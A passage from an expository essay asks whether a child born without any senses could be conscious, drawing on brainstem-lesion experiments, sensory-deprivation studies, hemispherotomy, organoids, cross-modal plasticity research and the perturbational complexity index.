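In the 1870s the German physician Adolf Strümpell treated a shoemaker's apprentice of about fifteen who had no feeling anywhere in his body. He could see with only one eye and hear with only one ear. When Strümpell closed the good eye and plugged the good ear, the boy soon fell asleep. For decades, textbooks cited the case as evidence that a brain falls asleep when stimulation stops.

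By 1930 at least one prominent neurologist thought the boy's illness had been hysterical and that he might have fallen asleep through suggestion. Doctors would now call such an illness a functional disorder, in which a person really cannot feel or move but the nerves are undamaged. If the boy had this disorder, signals from his skin and muscles were probably still reaching his brain, so closing his eye and ear would not have cut off its input. He was also ill in bed, where a covered eye and a quiet room could make anyone drowsy.

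Even if he had lost all input, his sleep would not show that he was unconscious, because he could have been dreaming. At most, we could learn from his case what a developed brain needs to stay awake.

The American psychologist William James saw the boy as a test of his theory that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. If the theory was right, somebody who felt nothing in his body should have no emotions. But the boy had shown shame after soiling his bed, and grief that he could no longer taste a favourite dish. James replied that the boy might have expressed these emotions without feeling them. That is possible, but James had little reason to believe it apart from his theory.

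### What keeps the cortex awake

In the 1930s, the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer tested whether the brain needs sensory input to stay awake by cutting through the brainstems of cats. When he cut at the bottom of the brainstem, separating the brain from the spinal cord, the cortex continued to alternate between waking and sleeping. When he cut higher, through the midbrain, the cortex seemed to sleep permanently and showed large, slow waves. Bremer concluded that the cortex slept because the higher cut had removed most of its sensory input.

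But the higher cut had also separated the cortex from most of the brainstem. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the reticular formation, a network of cells in the core of the brainstem, in lightly anaesthetised cats. The stimulation replaced the slow waves in the cortex with the small, fast waves of an alert animal. Donald Lindsley and colleagues then damaged only the sensory pathways in some cats and only the reticular formation in others. The first group could still wake up, but the second stayed in a state like deep sleep.

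In the late 1950s, Moruzzi's group made a cut through the middle of the pons, the part of the brainstem just below the midbrain. The table compares this cut with Bremer's.

| Where the cut was | Senses still connected to the cortex | Pattern in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the brainstem | Sight, hearing, smell, taste, balance, feeling in the face | Waking and sleeping alternate |
| Middle of the pons | Sight and smell | Mostly waking |
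| Midbrain | Sight and smell | Continuous sleep at first |

The cuts through the pons and the midbrain left the same two senses connected, so sensory input cannot explain the difference in their effects. The short stretch of brainstem between the cuts must contain something that keeps the cortex awake. Sensory signals normally help, since they also reach the reticular formation, but the brainstem can maintain much of this wakefulness without them. The sleep that followed the midbrain cut was not permanent, since periods of the waking pattern returned in animals kept alive for a week or more.

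These experiments suggest that a brain can stay awake without sensory input, contrary to a common assumption about Case C. The child still has its brainstem, which might keep the cortex awake. But a waking pattern in a cat's cortex is only indirect evidence of experience, and the cats had developed normally before the operation.

### Students in cubicles

In the early 1950s, researchers in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University reduced people's sensory input without surgery. They paid male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a lit cubicle, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes. Gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a foam pillow and the hum of machinery covered most sounds. Most of the students gave up within two or three days.

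The students slept a great deal at first, then grew restless and found it hard to think about anything for long. Many began to hallucinate, usually seeing dots and lines at first and sometimes whole scenes later. One student saw a procession of squirrels marching across the snow with sacks over their shoulders.

Some of the effects may have come from what the volunteers expected. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe had people sign a release form, showed them a panic button, and put them in an ordinary room. These people reported several of the same symptoms without any sensory deprivation.

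The McGill students had plenty of sensory input, although they are often described as having none. Light reached their eyes all day, and they could feel the bed, their breathing and their full stomachs, but this input lacked variety. Their hallucinations still show that the brain can produce detailed visual experience that does not match anything in front of the eyes. However, the students had seen squirrels, sacks and snow before, and the child in Case B or C would have no such memories.

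### Dreams, ketamine and paralysis

*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) collects examples of more severe disconnection. It begins with partial losses, such as those of adults who go blind but still have visual dreams. Surgeons can also produce sights, sounds, touches and feelings from inside the body by stimulating the cortex directly, bypassing the sensory pathways.

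Dreaming shows that a whole brain can be conscious with very little input. During sleep, chemical changes in the brain keep most sensory signals from having their usual effect on the cortex and inhibit the neurons that move the muscles. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine goes further and blocks signals from both the surroundings and the body. Surgeons can then operate, but some patients later describe vivid and occasionally terrifying experiences.

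In these two states the nerves remain intact and the disconnection is temporary. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks and damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In the worst cases the patient is completely paralysed, even in the face and eyes, and many sensory nerves stop working. Doctors can mistake this for brain death, but scans show a normal brain, and the limited recordings of its electrical activity show a normal waking pattern or slight slowing. Many patients report vivid dreams and hallucinations early in the illness, while they can still communicate. Some who recover remember being conscious while completely paralysed, although others are confused or remember little.

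Memories can be misleading, since a patient might have had the remembered experience later, while recovering. Researchers have therefore also looked for evidence of consciousness during the paralysis, and found that some patients' brains responded to sounds or spoken commands. This is better evidence, but it depends on hearing, so it can only confirm consciousness in patients who have kept at least one sense.

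### A man who could not hear the instructions

Bayne and colleagues also cite a conscious patient who, they say, had completely lost sight, hearing, touch and movement. The original case report, *Probing consciousness in a sensory-disconnected paralyzed patient* (Rohaut, Raimondo and colleagues, 2017), describes a less complete loss.

The patient, a 63-year-old man, had a brainstem stroke after abdominal surgery. He seemed awake but did not move his limbs or face, even in response to pain. His eyes bobbed up and down without following anything. He did not blink when something approached his eyes or startle at loud noises. By the usual behavioural tests he was in a vegetative state, meaning awake without any sign of awareness. But the stroke had hit the upper medulla and lower pons, and damage there can leave a person locked in but conscious.

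Doctors often test such patients by recording their brain activity while asking them to imagine something or count sounds. This man was severely deaf, so he could not hear the instructions, and attempts to show him written ones failed. When the team stimulated the nerves in his arms, the normal first response was missing on one side of the cortex and severely altered on the other.

The team therefore measured his brain's background activity with 256 electrodes on his head. They had already trained a computer program to tell vegetative patients from minimally conscious ones, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. The program combines many measurements, including how complex the signal is and how much information distant brain areas share. It gave a 71% probability that he was minimally conscious or better. Several of the measurements looked more like those of fully conscious people.

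This encouraged the team to keep trying to reach him through his eyes, and they eventually saw him follow a mirror. A week after the recording, he consistently looked up or down when they showed him a large arrow pointing that way, and could keep this up for tens of seconds. This is strong evidence that he understood the arrow and acted on it.

The recording gave the first evidence that the man was conscious, but his behaviour confirmed it, and he needed sight for that. He had 63 years of experience behind him and was conscious with very little sensory input, but his case does not show that anyone can be conscious with none.

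A case with a different injury is relevant to what the child in Case B might feel. *Cerebral hypoxia, missing cortical somatosensory evoked potentials and recovery of consciousness* describes a woman whose auditory cortex was the only main sensory area that looked undamaged on a scan. She recovered enough to enjoy sophisticated games with sound. She also suffered badly from a toothache but could not tell where it was. The case report suggests that she had lost the part of the cortex that locates pain but kept a part that makes it unpleasant. If so, a person can feel pain without a clear sense of which part of the body hurts. A child who has never touched anything could then suffer even if it had only a vague idea of its own body.

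### Islands of awareness

We know about the experiences in all these cases because some connection remained or could return. Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for something more isolated: a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by any signal from the world or the body and cannot affect any movement. The child in Case C would have such a stream if it were conscious and could not act. The subject of an island of awareness could never report it, which makes it difficult for anyone else to know that it exists.

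The most useful human evidence comes from hemispherotomy, an operation for children with severe epilepsy. The surgeon cuts the connections between a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain, but leaves the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The seizures can then no longer spread. The child remains conscious, because the other hemisphere still works. The isolated tissue receives no signals from the eyes, ears or body, though in some patients it may still receive signals about smells.

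*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of ten children before and after such an operation. Surgeons isolated an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of the brain in three. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery. They were awake for both, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers used 19 electrodes on the scalp and removed any stretch of the recording that contained epileptic activity.

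They measured two things. One was the strength of slow waves, between half a wave and two waves per second. The other was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of the signal falls from slow waves to fast ones. If P is power and f is frequency, then approximately

P(f) ∝ f^β,

where β is the spectral exponent. If β is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate. In earlier studies, the exponent was more negative in deep sleep and under most kinds of anaesthesia. It stayed closer to its waking value during ketamine dreams, when people are unresponsive but conscious.

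After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The connected hemisphere did not change significantly on either measure. The researchers compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children recorded during a nap. Before surgery, the damaged cortex had values between those of waking and light sleep. Afterwards, its values were typical of deep sleep, while the connected hemisphere still appeared awake. In some children, this difference was present nearly three years after the operation.

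The pattern resembled natural sleep, but the slow waves were smaller and lasted longer, and the isolated cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during sleep. The lack of spindles is consistent with the surgery, which had cut the cortex off from the thalamus.

### Why the inference is provisional

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none. The silent periods underlying slow waves interrupt the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. Sleepers who wake and say they were experiencing nothing have usually just had strong slow waves and little fast brain activity.

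But they call the inference provisional, for good reasons. People sometimes dream even in deep sleep. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and plainly conscious. Scalp electrodes can miss a small area that behaves differently from its surroundings. The study had only ten participants, and activity in their damaged cortex was already slightly slow before surgery. Above all, researchers tested the spectral exponent on people with whole brains who could report their experiences, at least afterwards, and nobody can check it against a report from an isolated hemisphere.

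Brain scans have been more favourable to the idea that an isolated hemisphere could be an island of awareness. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) found that the isolated hemispheres of two children kept some of their normal networks, and a computer program matched their activity to that of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 people after the operation. In the eight isolated hemispheres with little enough damage to analyse, areas of the default mode network still rose and fell in activity together, much as in healthy people, though the network's usual alternation with other areas was weaker.

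Bauer and colleagues call activity in the default mode network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful, because people can have vivid experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt the network. The network can also persist in unconscious people, so the scans are compatible with the slow waves. The electrical recordings are better evidence about awareness here, because researchers have shown that they track whether people report experiences.

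If the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, it is further evidence, like deep sleep, that having many neurons and connections is not sufficient for consciousness.

The result is less informative about the child because the operation removes sensory signals and also disconnects the cortex from the thalamus and the brainstem, both of which the child in Case C keeps. The connected hemispheres lost their links to the other hemisphere without falling asleep, and *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* found that cutting those links in adults does not produce sleep in one hemisphere. The slow waves are therefore likely caused by the loss of signals from below the cortex. Given the experiments on cats, the loss of arousal from the brainstem probably matters more than the loss of sights and sounds.

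### Cortex in slabs, pigs' brains and organoids

Igor Timofeev and colleagues isolated small slabs of cortex in living animals by cutting underneath them. A slab of about 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly silent, with a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres, with ten times the area, produced slow waves about once a second. More connected tissue produced more activity, but that activity resembled dreamless sleep, and the experiment gives no sign that an even larger slab would wake up.

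An isolated whole brain might behave differently, because it would keep its brainstem. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues used a system called BrainEx to pump a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for up to four hours. Circulation and many cell functions returned for several hours, and some synapses, the junctions between neurons, became active. No activity spread across the whole brain. But the blood substitute contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the brains could have regained consciousness without it. In earlier experiments without such a drug, isolated guinea pig brains at low temperature could still pass signals along chains of several neurons.

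Bayne and colleagues note that repeating the pig experiment at body temperature without the drug would immediately raise the question of whether the brain was an island of awareness. Even if the brain were conscious for a short time, it might need input to stay conscious.

Unlike the brains of pigs and epilepsy patients, cerebral organoids have never received sensory signals, which makes them closer to Case C in this respect. Scientists grow these small pieces of brain-like tissue from stem cells. The tissue organises itself into layers of neurons and other cells, and by 2019 some organoids had produced bursts of electrical waves that resembled certain features of recordings from premature babies.

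In 2025 Tal Sharf's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported finer structure in this activity. Neurons in human organoids fired in repeating sequences, although no sensory signal had ever reached them. Similar sequences in the adult brain help to represent events and places. The organoids had no events or places to represent, which suggests that part of the brain's basic organisation forms before any experience.

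An ordered sequence of firing falls far short of consciousness. Organoids are tiny, and most have no blood vessels, no working thalamus and no brainstem to control their arousal. A test designed for adult brains might also mislead us, because an organoid could produce a familiar pattern without having any experience, or have an experience while producing a pattern nobody recognises.

In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The human neurons grew much larger than similar neurons in a dish, and some of them responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. Sensory input may have helped them mature, but the transplants also gained a blood supply and chemical signals from the surrounding brain, so the experiment does not show how much of the growth depended on sensation.

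### Does arousal cause consciousness, or is it part of it?

Researchers often say that the brainstem "enables" consciousness. Bayne and colleagues point out that this can mean two things. The brainstem may cause consciousness by bringing the cortex into a state in which it produces experience, much as lightning can start a forest fire that a burning cigarette could also have started. Alternatively, brainstem activity may be part of consciousness itself, as the burning trees are part of the fire.

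If arousal is only a cause of consciousness, something else could replace it. A surgeon might, in principle, wake an isolated hemisphere with electrical stimulation or drugs, and the cortex alone would then be conscious. If arousal is a part of consciousness, an isolated hemisphere could never be conscious, however active it became, but a complete brain in a dish might be. The answer could also differ between structures. The brainstem might only trigger consciousness, while the parts of the thalamus that connect distant areas of the cortex might be part of its basis.

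Experiments on slices of ferret cortex support part of the first view. Drugs that imitate chemical signals from the brainstem can replace the slow, sleep-like pattern with more continuous activity, so a substitute can produce at least some of the electrical effects of arousal. Recordings from a slice cannot show whether a cortex in this state would have any experience. Björn Merker holds that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness by itself. If he is right, the brainstem does more than arouse the cortex.

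The distinction matters little for a child in Case C with a healthy brainstem, because arousal would be present either way. It matters more if the brainstem needs signals from the body to work normally, because removing those signals could then remove arousal too.

### A brain that never had input

A brain that loses its senses keeps the connections they helped build, but the child in Case C would have to develop without those senses. To know how this would affect the child's brain, we need evidence about what sensory signals contribute to brain development.

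Much of the brain's early activity does not depend on events outside the body. In several species, neighbouring cells in the retina fire together in waves long before the eyes can see. These waves travel along the optic nerve and help the brain organise its visual connections. The inner ear also produces bursts of activity before it can respond to sound. Two children blind from birth may therefore have received very different signals. A child whose eyes never formed would have missed the waves, while a child whose retinas failed shortly before birth might have had them for months.

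Signals from the body matter at this stage too. In 2007 Mathieu Milh and colleagues found that when very premature babies twitched a hand or foot, the twitch often set off a burst of activity in the part of the cortex that deals with touch and movement. The child in Case B would keep this feedback, but the child in Case C would not. In newborn rats, similar bursts continue less often after researchers cut the spinal cord, so the developing cortex seems able to generate some of this activity itself.

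In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues studied mice genetically altered so that their neurons could not release any of the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Their brains still formed the main regions and layers, and neurons grew towards their usual targets and made synapses. Many of the neurons then died, and the mice did not survive birth. Genes and chemical guidance can therefore build a surprisingly complete brain without ordinary communication between its neurons, but the brain can't maintain itself that way. These mice lacked signals within the brain as well as signals from outside, so their condition was much worse than Case C.

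The effects of removing a single sense depend on how and when researchers remove it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for the first few months and found that most cells in the visual cortex no longer responded to that eye. When they closed both eyes, most of the cells still responded to light after the eyes were reopened, although many did so abnormally. Hubel and Wiesel had expected the damage to be twice as bad. With both eyes closed, neither could take over the available connections, as the open eye had done when only one was closed.

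Jean-Pierre Bourgeois and Pasko Rakic examined monkeys that had lost both eyes in the first half of gestation. Their visual cortex was smaller than normal, but it still had the usual layers and about the usual density of synapses. This supports a weak version of premise 2, that a child born without sight would have richly connected tissue even in areas that normally serve vision. But the monkeys kept their other senses, and we cannot infer how well the neurons work together from the number and density of synapses.

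Nobody has removed every sense from an animal before birth and kept it alive long enough to study its brain, and it would be hard to justify doing so. Combining results from studies of the loss of a single sense could be misleading, because the remaining senses may support the parts of the brain that have lost their usual input. In Case C, no senses remain to do this.

If Frohlich and Bayne are right that a young brain needs signals from the body to stay conscious, the child in Case C might begin life in almost continuous sleep. That would not necessarily stop its development, since a fetus also sleeps most of the time while its brain grows. But a sleeping fetus still twitches and feels its limbs move, and this child would have to mature without that feedback.

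## What would be observable in the child's brain?

In Case A, a scan would probably show the usual lobes and folds, but areas that normally handle sight and sound would respond to touch. This prediction is based on studies of people born blind, people born deaf and a very small number of deafblind people. Nobody has scanned a person in Case B or C, so predictions about those cases are inferences.

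### Visual cortex without sight

The visual areas of the cortex are 20% to 25% smaller by volume in people blind from birth, according to *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain* (Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues, 2011). But these areas are still active. The team found that, at rest, the visual cortex used about 15% more glucose in 12 people blind from birth than in 13 sighted people.

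Parts of the cortex are also thicker. *Multisystemic Increment of Cortical Thickness in Congenital Blind Children* (Inuggi, Pichiecchio and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 blind children, 15 with low vision and 18 sighted, all aged 2 to 12. The blind children had thicker cortex in several areas, some at the back of the brain and others further forward. The children with low vision did not, and the average thickness of the whole cortex did not differ significantly between the groups. A thicker area can still have less volume if its surface is smaller.

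The likely explanation is that blind children lose fewer synapses. In the visual cortex, synapse density rises to about 150% of the adult level between 4 and 12 months of age, with or without sight. It then falls as the brain prunes the surplus, and this pruning depends on sight. If this is right, the child in Case A may have more connections than usual in some areas, because fewer were pruned without sensory experience. These areas would count as more complex than a sighted child's if complexity were measured by the number of connections. However, MRI cannot count synapses, and thickness also depends on other things, such as the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.

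The remaining senses use the brain areas left idle, which neuroscientists call cross-modal plasticity. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, Ptito, Matteau and colleagues (2012) trained eight blind people and ten blindfolded sighted people to recognise shapes with the tongue. Seven of the eight had been blind from birth and the other from early life. A small plate with 144 electrical contacts drew a square, a triangle, a rectangle or the letter E on the tongue. Both groups learned the task equally well within four days. When they did the task in the scanner, the blind people used large parts of the visual cortex, including areas that sighted people use to recognise shapes by eye. The blindfolded people used only a few of these areas. Four days is very little time for new long-distance connections to grow, so the training probably strengthened existing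 ones.

Sound can have a similar effect. *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing* (Jiang, Stecker and colleagues, 2016) reports that an area which normally responds to moving images responded more strongly to moving sounds in people who had gone blind early. Losing or regaining sight later in life made no noticeable difference. The child in Case A could not hear these sounds, but something moving across its skin might activate the same area.

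These findings don't show that a blind person sees with the fingers or tongue. Ptito and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex made people who had gone blind early feel touches on the body. Similar stimulation can disrupt their Braille reading, so the visual cortex contributes to that task. Activity in the child's visual cortex would therefore be poor evidence of visual experience, even if the child were conscious.

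### Auditory cortex without hearing

In people born deaf, auditory cortex can respond to sight and touch. *Enhanced peripheral visual processing in congenitally deaf humans* (Scott, Karns and colleagues, 2014) compared how the brains of nine people born deaf and seven hearing people responded to flashing lights. In the deaf group, the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive, responded more to lights far from the centre of vision than to lights near it. The hearing group did not show this pattern.

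The evidence about touch matters more for the child, and *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* (Villwock and Grin, 2022) reviews it. One team blew puffs of air onto the faces of 13 people born deaf and found stronger responses in their primary auditory cortex than in hearing people's. Two puffs could also make the deaf people see a single flash as two. Another team applied vibrations to the thumb and found stronger and more widespread activity in the auditory areas of six deaf people than in those of six hearing people. But a recording from one 28-year-old born deaf showed no response to touch in the auditory areas.

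Villwock and Grin point out that many of these studies do not separate the effects of deafness from those of language. Some deaf participants had used a sign language from birth, others had learned one late, and a few had never learned one. A deaf child with no language might therefore differ from deaf adults who have signed all their lives.

Structural changes are less dramatic. *Brain plasticity following sensory loss* (Kupers and Ptito, 2023) describes a meta-analysis in which the most consistent finding in deaf people was a smaller volume of grey matter around the auditory cortex. Cross-modal changes can also occur in people who were not born deaf. *Reduced Visual‐Cortex Reorganization Before and After Cochlear Implantation* (Weglage, Layer and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger links between visual and auditory cortex in 17 adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak than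 in 17 hearing adults.

### An organisation that needs neither sense in particular

Some of the cortex seems to develop a similar organisation whether sight or hearing is missing. In 2023 Francesca Setti and colleagues presented the same film story as sound alone to people born blind and as silent pictures to people born deaf. They also tested sighted and hearing people, with around ten participants in each group. Activity in the superior temporal cortex, an area at the side of the brain that combines sights and sounds, rose and fell at similar times in the blind listeners and deaf viewers. These people had never experienced sight and sound together, so the area can develop this organisation without that experience. The similarity depended mainly on simple features of the sounds and images.

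Giada Lettieri and colleagues used the film to study emotion in 2024. They found that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex distinguished kinds of emotion in a similar way whether people had heard the film, seen it or both, and whether or not they had been born blind or deaf. This makes it more plausible that the child in Case A would develop the brain systems for emotion, which fits the behaviour of Heurtin and of the girl whom Goodenough observed. But every participant could see or hear. The brain might need at least one of these senses to develop those systems, and only studies of people born without both could rule that out.

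### Brains that lack both senses

The closest data on Case A come from Cuba. In *Cross-Modal Plasticity in Cuban Visually-Impaired Child Cochlear Implant Candidates*, Charroó-Ruíz, Pérez-Abalo and colleagues (2012) tested 12 profoundly deaf children with poor sight, aged 3 to 15, and 23 children with normal sight and hearing. Two of the deaf children, boys of 8 and 14, had been deaf from birth and could not perceive light.

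The researchers sent weak electrical pulses through nerves at the children's wrists and ankles and recorded the response with 19 electrodes on the scalp. The touch area on the opposite side of the brain normally responds about 20 milliseconds after a pulse at the wrist. In the deaf children with poor sight, the response to pulses at the right wrist extended to electrodes over areas that normally process sound and sight. It spread furthest in the children with the poorest sight and the longest deafness, and did not spread in those with only mildly impaired sight. Pulses at the left wrist or the ankles produced no significant difference between the groups.

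This is good evidence that touch produces an unusual pattern in such children, but weaker evidence about where the activity comes from, because an electrode on the scalp also picks up signals from neighbouring tissue, and the response in the touch area was stronger than normal. The published averages also combine the two totally blind boys with six children who had some sight.

Research on deafblind adults consists mostly of single-case studies. In 2010 a team in Boston scanned a 37-year-old man who was born deaf and lost his sight at six after injuries to both eyes. He could read Braille, letters traced on his palm, and signs that he felt with his hand. All three activated the usual language areas in the left hemisphere, along with much of his visual cortex. A sighted and hearing interpreter who felt the same signs also used language areas, but much less of her visual cortex. The man said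 he had not pictured the letters or signs.

His case shows that a brain can process language received by touch in much the same areas as spoken language. It cannot show how visual cortex develops without sight, because he had been able to see for six years. He also had far more practice than the interpreter at reading by touch, which may explain some of the difference between them.

Villwock and Grin describe another man, who had lost his sight and hearing at 35. Three years later, words written on his hand activated language areas and part of his visual cortex, while meaningless strings of characters did not. His brain had developed with both senses, so we can learn even less from his case about a child born without them.

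*From Contact to Conversation* describes a larger comparison, which Berger made for her dissertation. She used near-infrared light to measure brain activity during conversation in users of protactile, a language that DeafBlind people in the United States have developed through touch. Protactile users relied on the same left-hemisphere language areas as sighted deaf signers. Mutual touch also activated areas like those that eye contact activates in sighted people. But adult protactile users also know other languages, so they are very different from a child who has none.

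We can predict with some confidence that the unused visual and auditory areas of the child in Case A would respond to touch, but not how strong or widespread the responses would be. We also cannot predict how far the child's language areas would develop if nobody taught it a language.

### Asleep or awake

The child's brain should alternate between sleep and waking, since the experiments on cats suggest that the brainstem can maintain this cycle with very little sensory input. The cycle could be out of step with the day, however, because light entering the eyes normally keeps the two aligned, and many totally blind people have a cycle that drifts later and later. A recording made only at noon might therefore catch the child in deep sleep and lead to the wrong conclusion. Recording for several days would avoid this mistake.

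An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, could also mislead a doctor. When a sighted person rests with closed eyes, the EEG usually shows alpha waves, about ten per second, over the back of the head. Sarasso and colleagues note that strong alpha waves are typically a useful sign of preserved brain function after an injury. But people born blind usually have weak alpha waves or none, even though they are plainly conscious, so a lack of alpha waves in the child would not be evidence of unconsciousness. Slow waves are more worrying but not decisive, because people who have taken the drug atropine can have large slow waves while awake and conscious.

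### Why resting networks are not enough

Researchers can also scan the child at rest and look for areas whose activity rises and falls together. These resting networks look different in people who went blind early. Burton, Snyder and Raichle (2014), in *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans*, found that the visual cortex had much stronger links with areas involved in memory and the control of attention in 14 such people than in 14 sighted people. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* reports stronger links with areas for language and Braille in people blind from birth. But Hou, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of Interhemispheric Functional Brain Connectivity in Early Blindness*, found weaker links between matching visual areas in the two hemispheres in 16 early blind people than in 16 sighted people.

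These resting networks would show that the unused visual areas had joined the rest of the brain, which supports premise 2 of the original argument, but they would not show that the child was conscious. In 2007 Justin Vincent and colleagues found similar networks in monkeys under anaesthesia deep enough to cause a profound loss of consciousness. The networks can persist because they partly reflect the brain's anatomical connections, and strongly connected areas tend to influence each other's activity whether or not the animal is conscious.

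How the pattern changes over time may be more informative. In 2015 Pablo Barttfeld and colleagues reported that the brains of awake monkeys moved through a rich variety of patterns, many of them unlike the anatomical wiring. Under anaesthesia, the patterns stayed closer to the wiring. But this method still only shows what the brain happens to be doing, and a quiet brain might be able to do much more.

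Simple responses to touch have the same limitation as resting networks. Charroó-Ruíz and colleagues sedated the two youngest children in their study and could still use the recordings, because sedation does not affect the early response to a pulse applied to the wrist. This response shows that a signal has reached the cortex, but it does not show that the child feels it.

### From a magnetic pulse to a score

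The perturbational complexity index (PCI) tests what the brain can do by disturbing it directly. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* outlines the procedure, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013:

1. **Pulse.** Hold a coil against the head and send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. The pulse produces a small electric current in the cortex below, which makes neurons fire. Repeat this many times.
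2. **Record.** Use EEG to record the first 300 milliseconds after each pulse, and average the recordings. Activity that has nothing to do with the pulse largely cancels out.
3. **Convert to ones and zeros.** Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals. For each place and moment, write 1 if the activity is significantly different from what it was before the pulses, and 0 if it is not. The result is a grid with a row for every place and a column for every moment.
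4. **Compress.** Count how many different pieces one needs to describe the grid. Repeated patterns need few pieces.
5. **Normalise.** Adjust the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones, so that researchers can compare different recordings.

Two strings of 16 digits illustrate the compression. It splits each string into pieces from left to right, ending a piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. An earlier occurrence counts even if it overlaps with the piece.

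| String | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110001110100101 | 0, 1, 10, 001, 1101, 0010, 1 | 7 |

Both strings contain eight ones and eight zeros. In the regular string, everything after the first two digits repeats what came before, so a single piece covers it. New sequences keep appearing in the irregular string, and its last piece is the digit left over at the end.

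The normalisation is

PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H),

where c is the number of pieces, L is the number of digits and H is the entropy of the ones and zeros. Here L is 16 and H is 1 bit, so the regular string scores 3 × 4/16 = 0.75 and the irregular one 7 × 4/16 = 1.75. Such short strings give inflated values. In a very long string, the score approaches 0 if the pattern is regular and 1 if it is random.

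PCI largely avoids Schleisman and Levin's objection about random noise, because averaging and the statistical test remove noise that the pulse did not cause. The grid compresses well if the response stays close to the coil, because most entries are zero, and also if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because the rows repeat each other. A high score therefore requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place, which is roughly what neural complexity was meant to capture.

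### How accurate is it?

Casali's team tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Healthy people scored at least 0.44 when awake and no more than 0.31 in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics the team used. Patients in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31, and those in a minimally conscious state between 0.32 and 0.49. Two locked-in patients, who could hardly move, scored as high as healthy people who were awake.

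In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold of 0.31 using 150 people who could say what they had experienced, at the time or afterwards. Of these, 102 were healthy and 48 had brain injuries. The threshold separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The team had chosen it to fit these people, so its results on others were a fairer test. It correctly identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, or 94.7%. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports 92% for a later, smaller group with the same threshold. In that group, patients capable of more complex behaviour did not score significantly higher than the others, which is encouraging for a child who can do little that observers understand.

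Nine of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients also scored above the threshold. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or their scores may have been false positives. Their behaviour could not show which explanation was right, and the same problem would arise with the child.

Evidence linking complexity to consciousness extends beyond PCI. Sarasso and colleagues found 182 studies that used measures related to complexity to assess consciousness. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious state. The studies used many methods, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any single one. But they all relied on reports or behaviour to decide who was conscious, and the evidence may look stronger than it is if researchers are less likely to publish failures.

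### A test without eyes, ears or answers

PCI would suit the child unusually well because the pulse bypasses the sense organs, and the child would not have to understand an instruction, pay attention or move. The version of PCI in *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* replaces the magnetic pulse with sounds, so it would not work for a deaf child. Deafness would remove one difficulty with the magnetic version. The coil clicks loudly, so researchers normally play noise to keep the brain's response to the click out of the recording. A child in Case A would not hear the click but could feel the coil's tap on its scalp, and a child in Case C would not feel the tap either.

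The standard method is hard to use in practice because, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, it needs at least 60 electrodes and complicated calculations. A quicker version uses fewer electrodes and detects consciousness almost as well, with a sensitivity of 91.9%. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) are working on measures that need no pulse, in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*.

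Age is the greater problem, because researchers calibrated PCI on adults and nobody appears to have validated it in infants. The method covers only the first 300 milliseconds after stimulation, but signals travel slowly in a young brain, so an infant could score low just because its response is late. The adult threshold of 0.31 would be more reliable once the child was older.

### Can a score stand in for a report?

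Bayne, Seth and Massimini proposed using measures such as PCI to look for islands of awareness. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, of the University of Liège, challenged this in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020). They asked whether one number can capture subjective experience, and whether a measure that works for one kind of brain can be applied to another.

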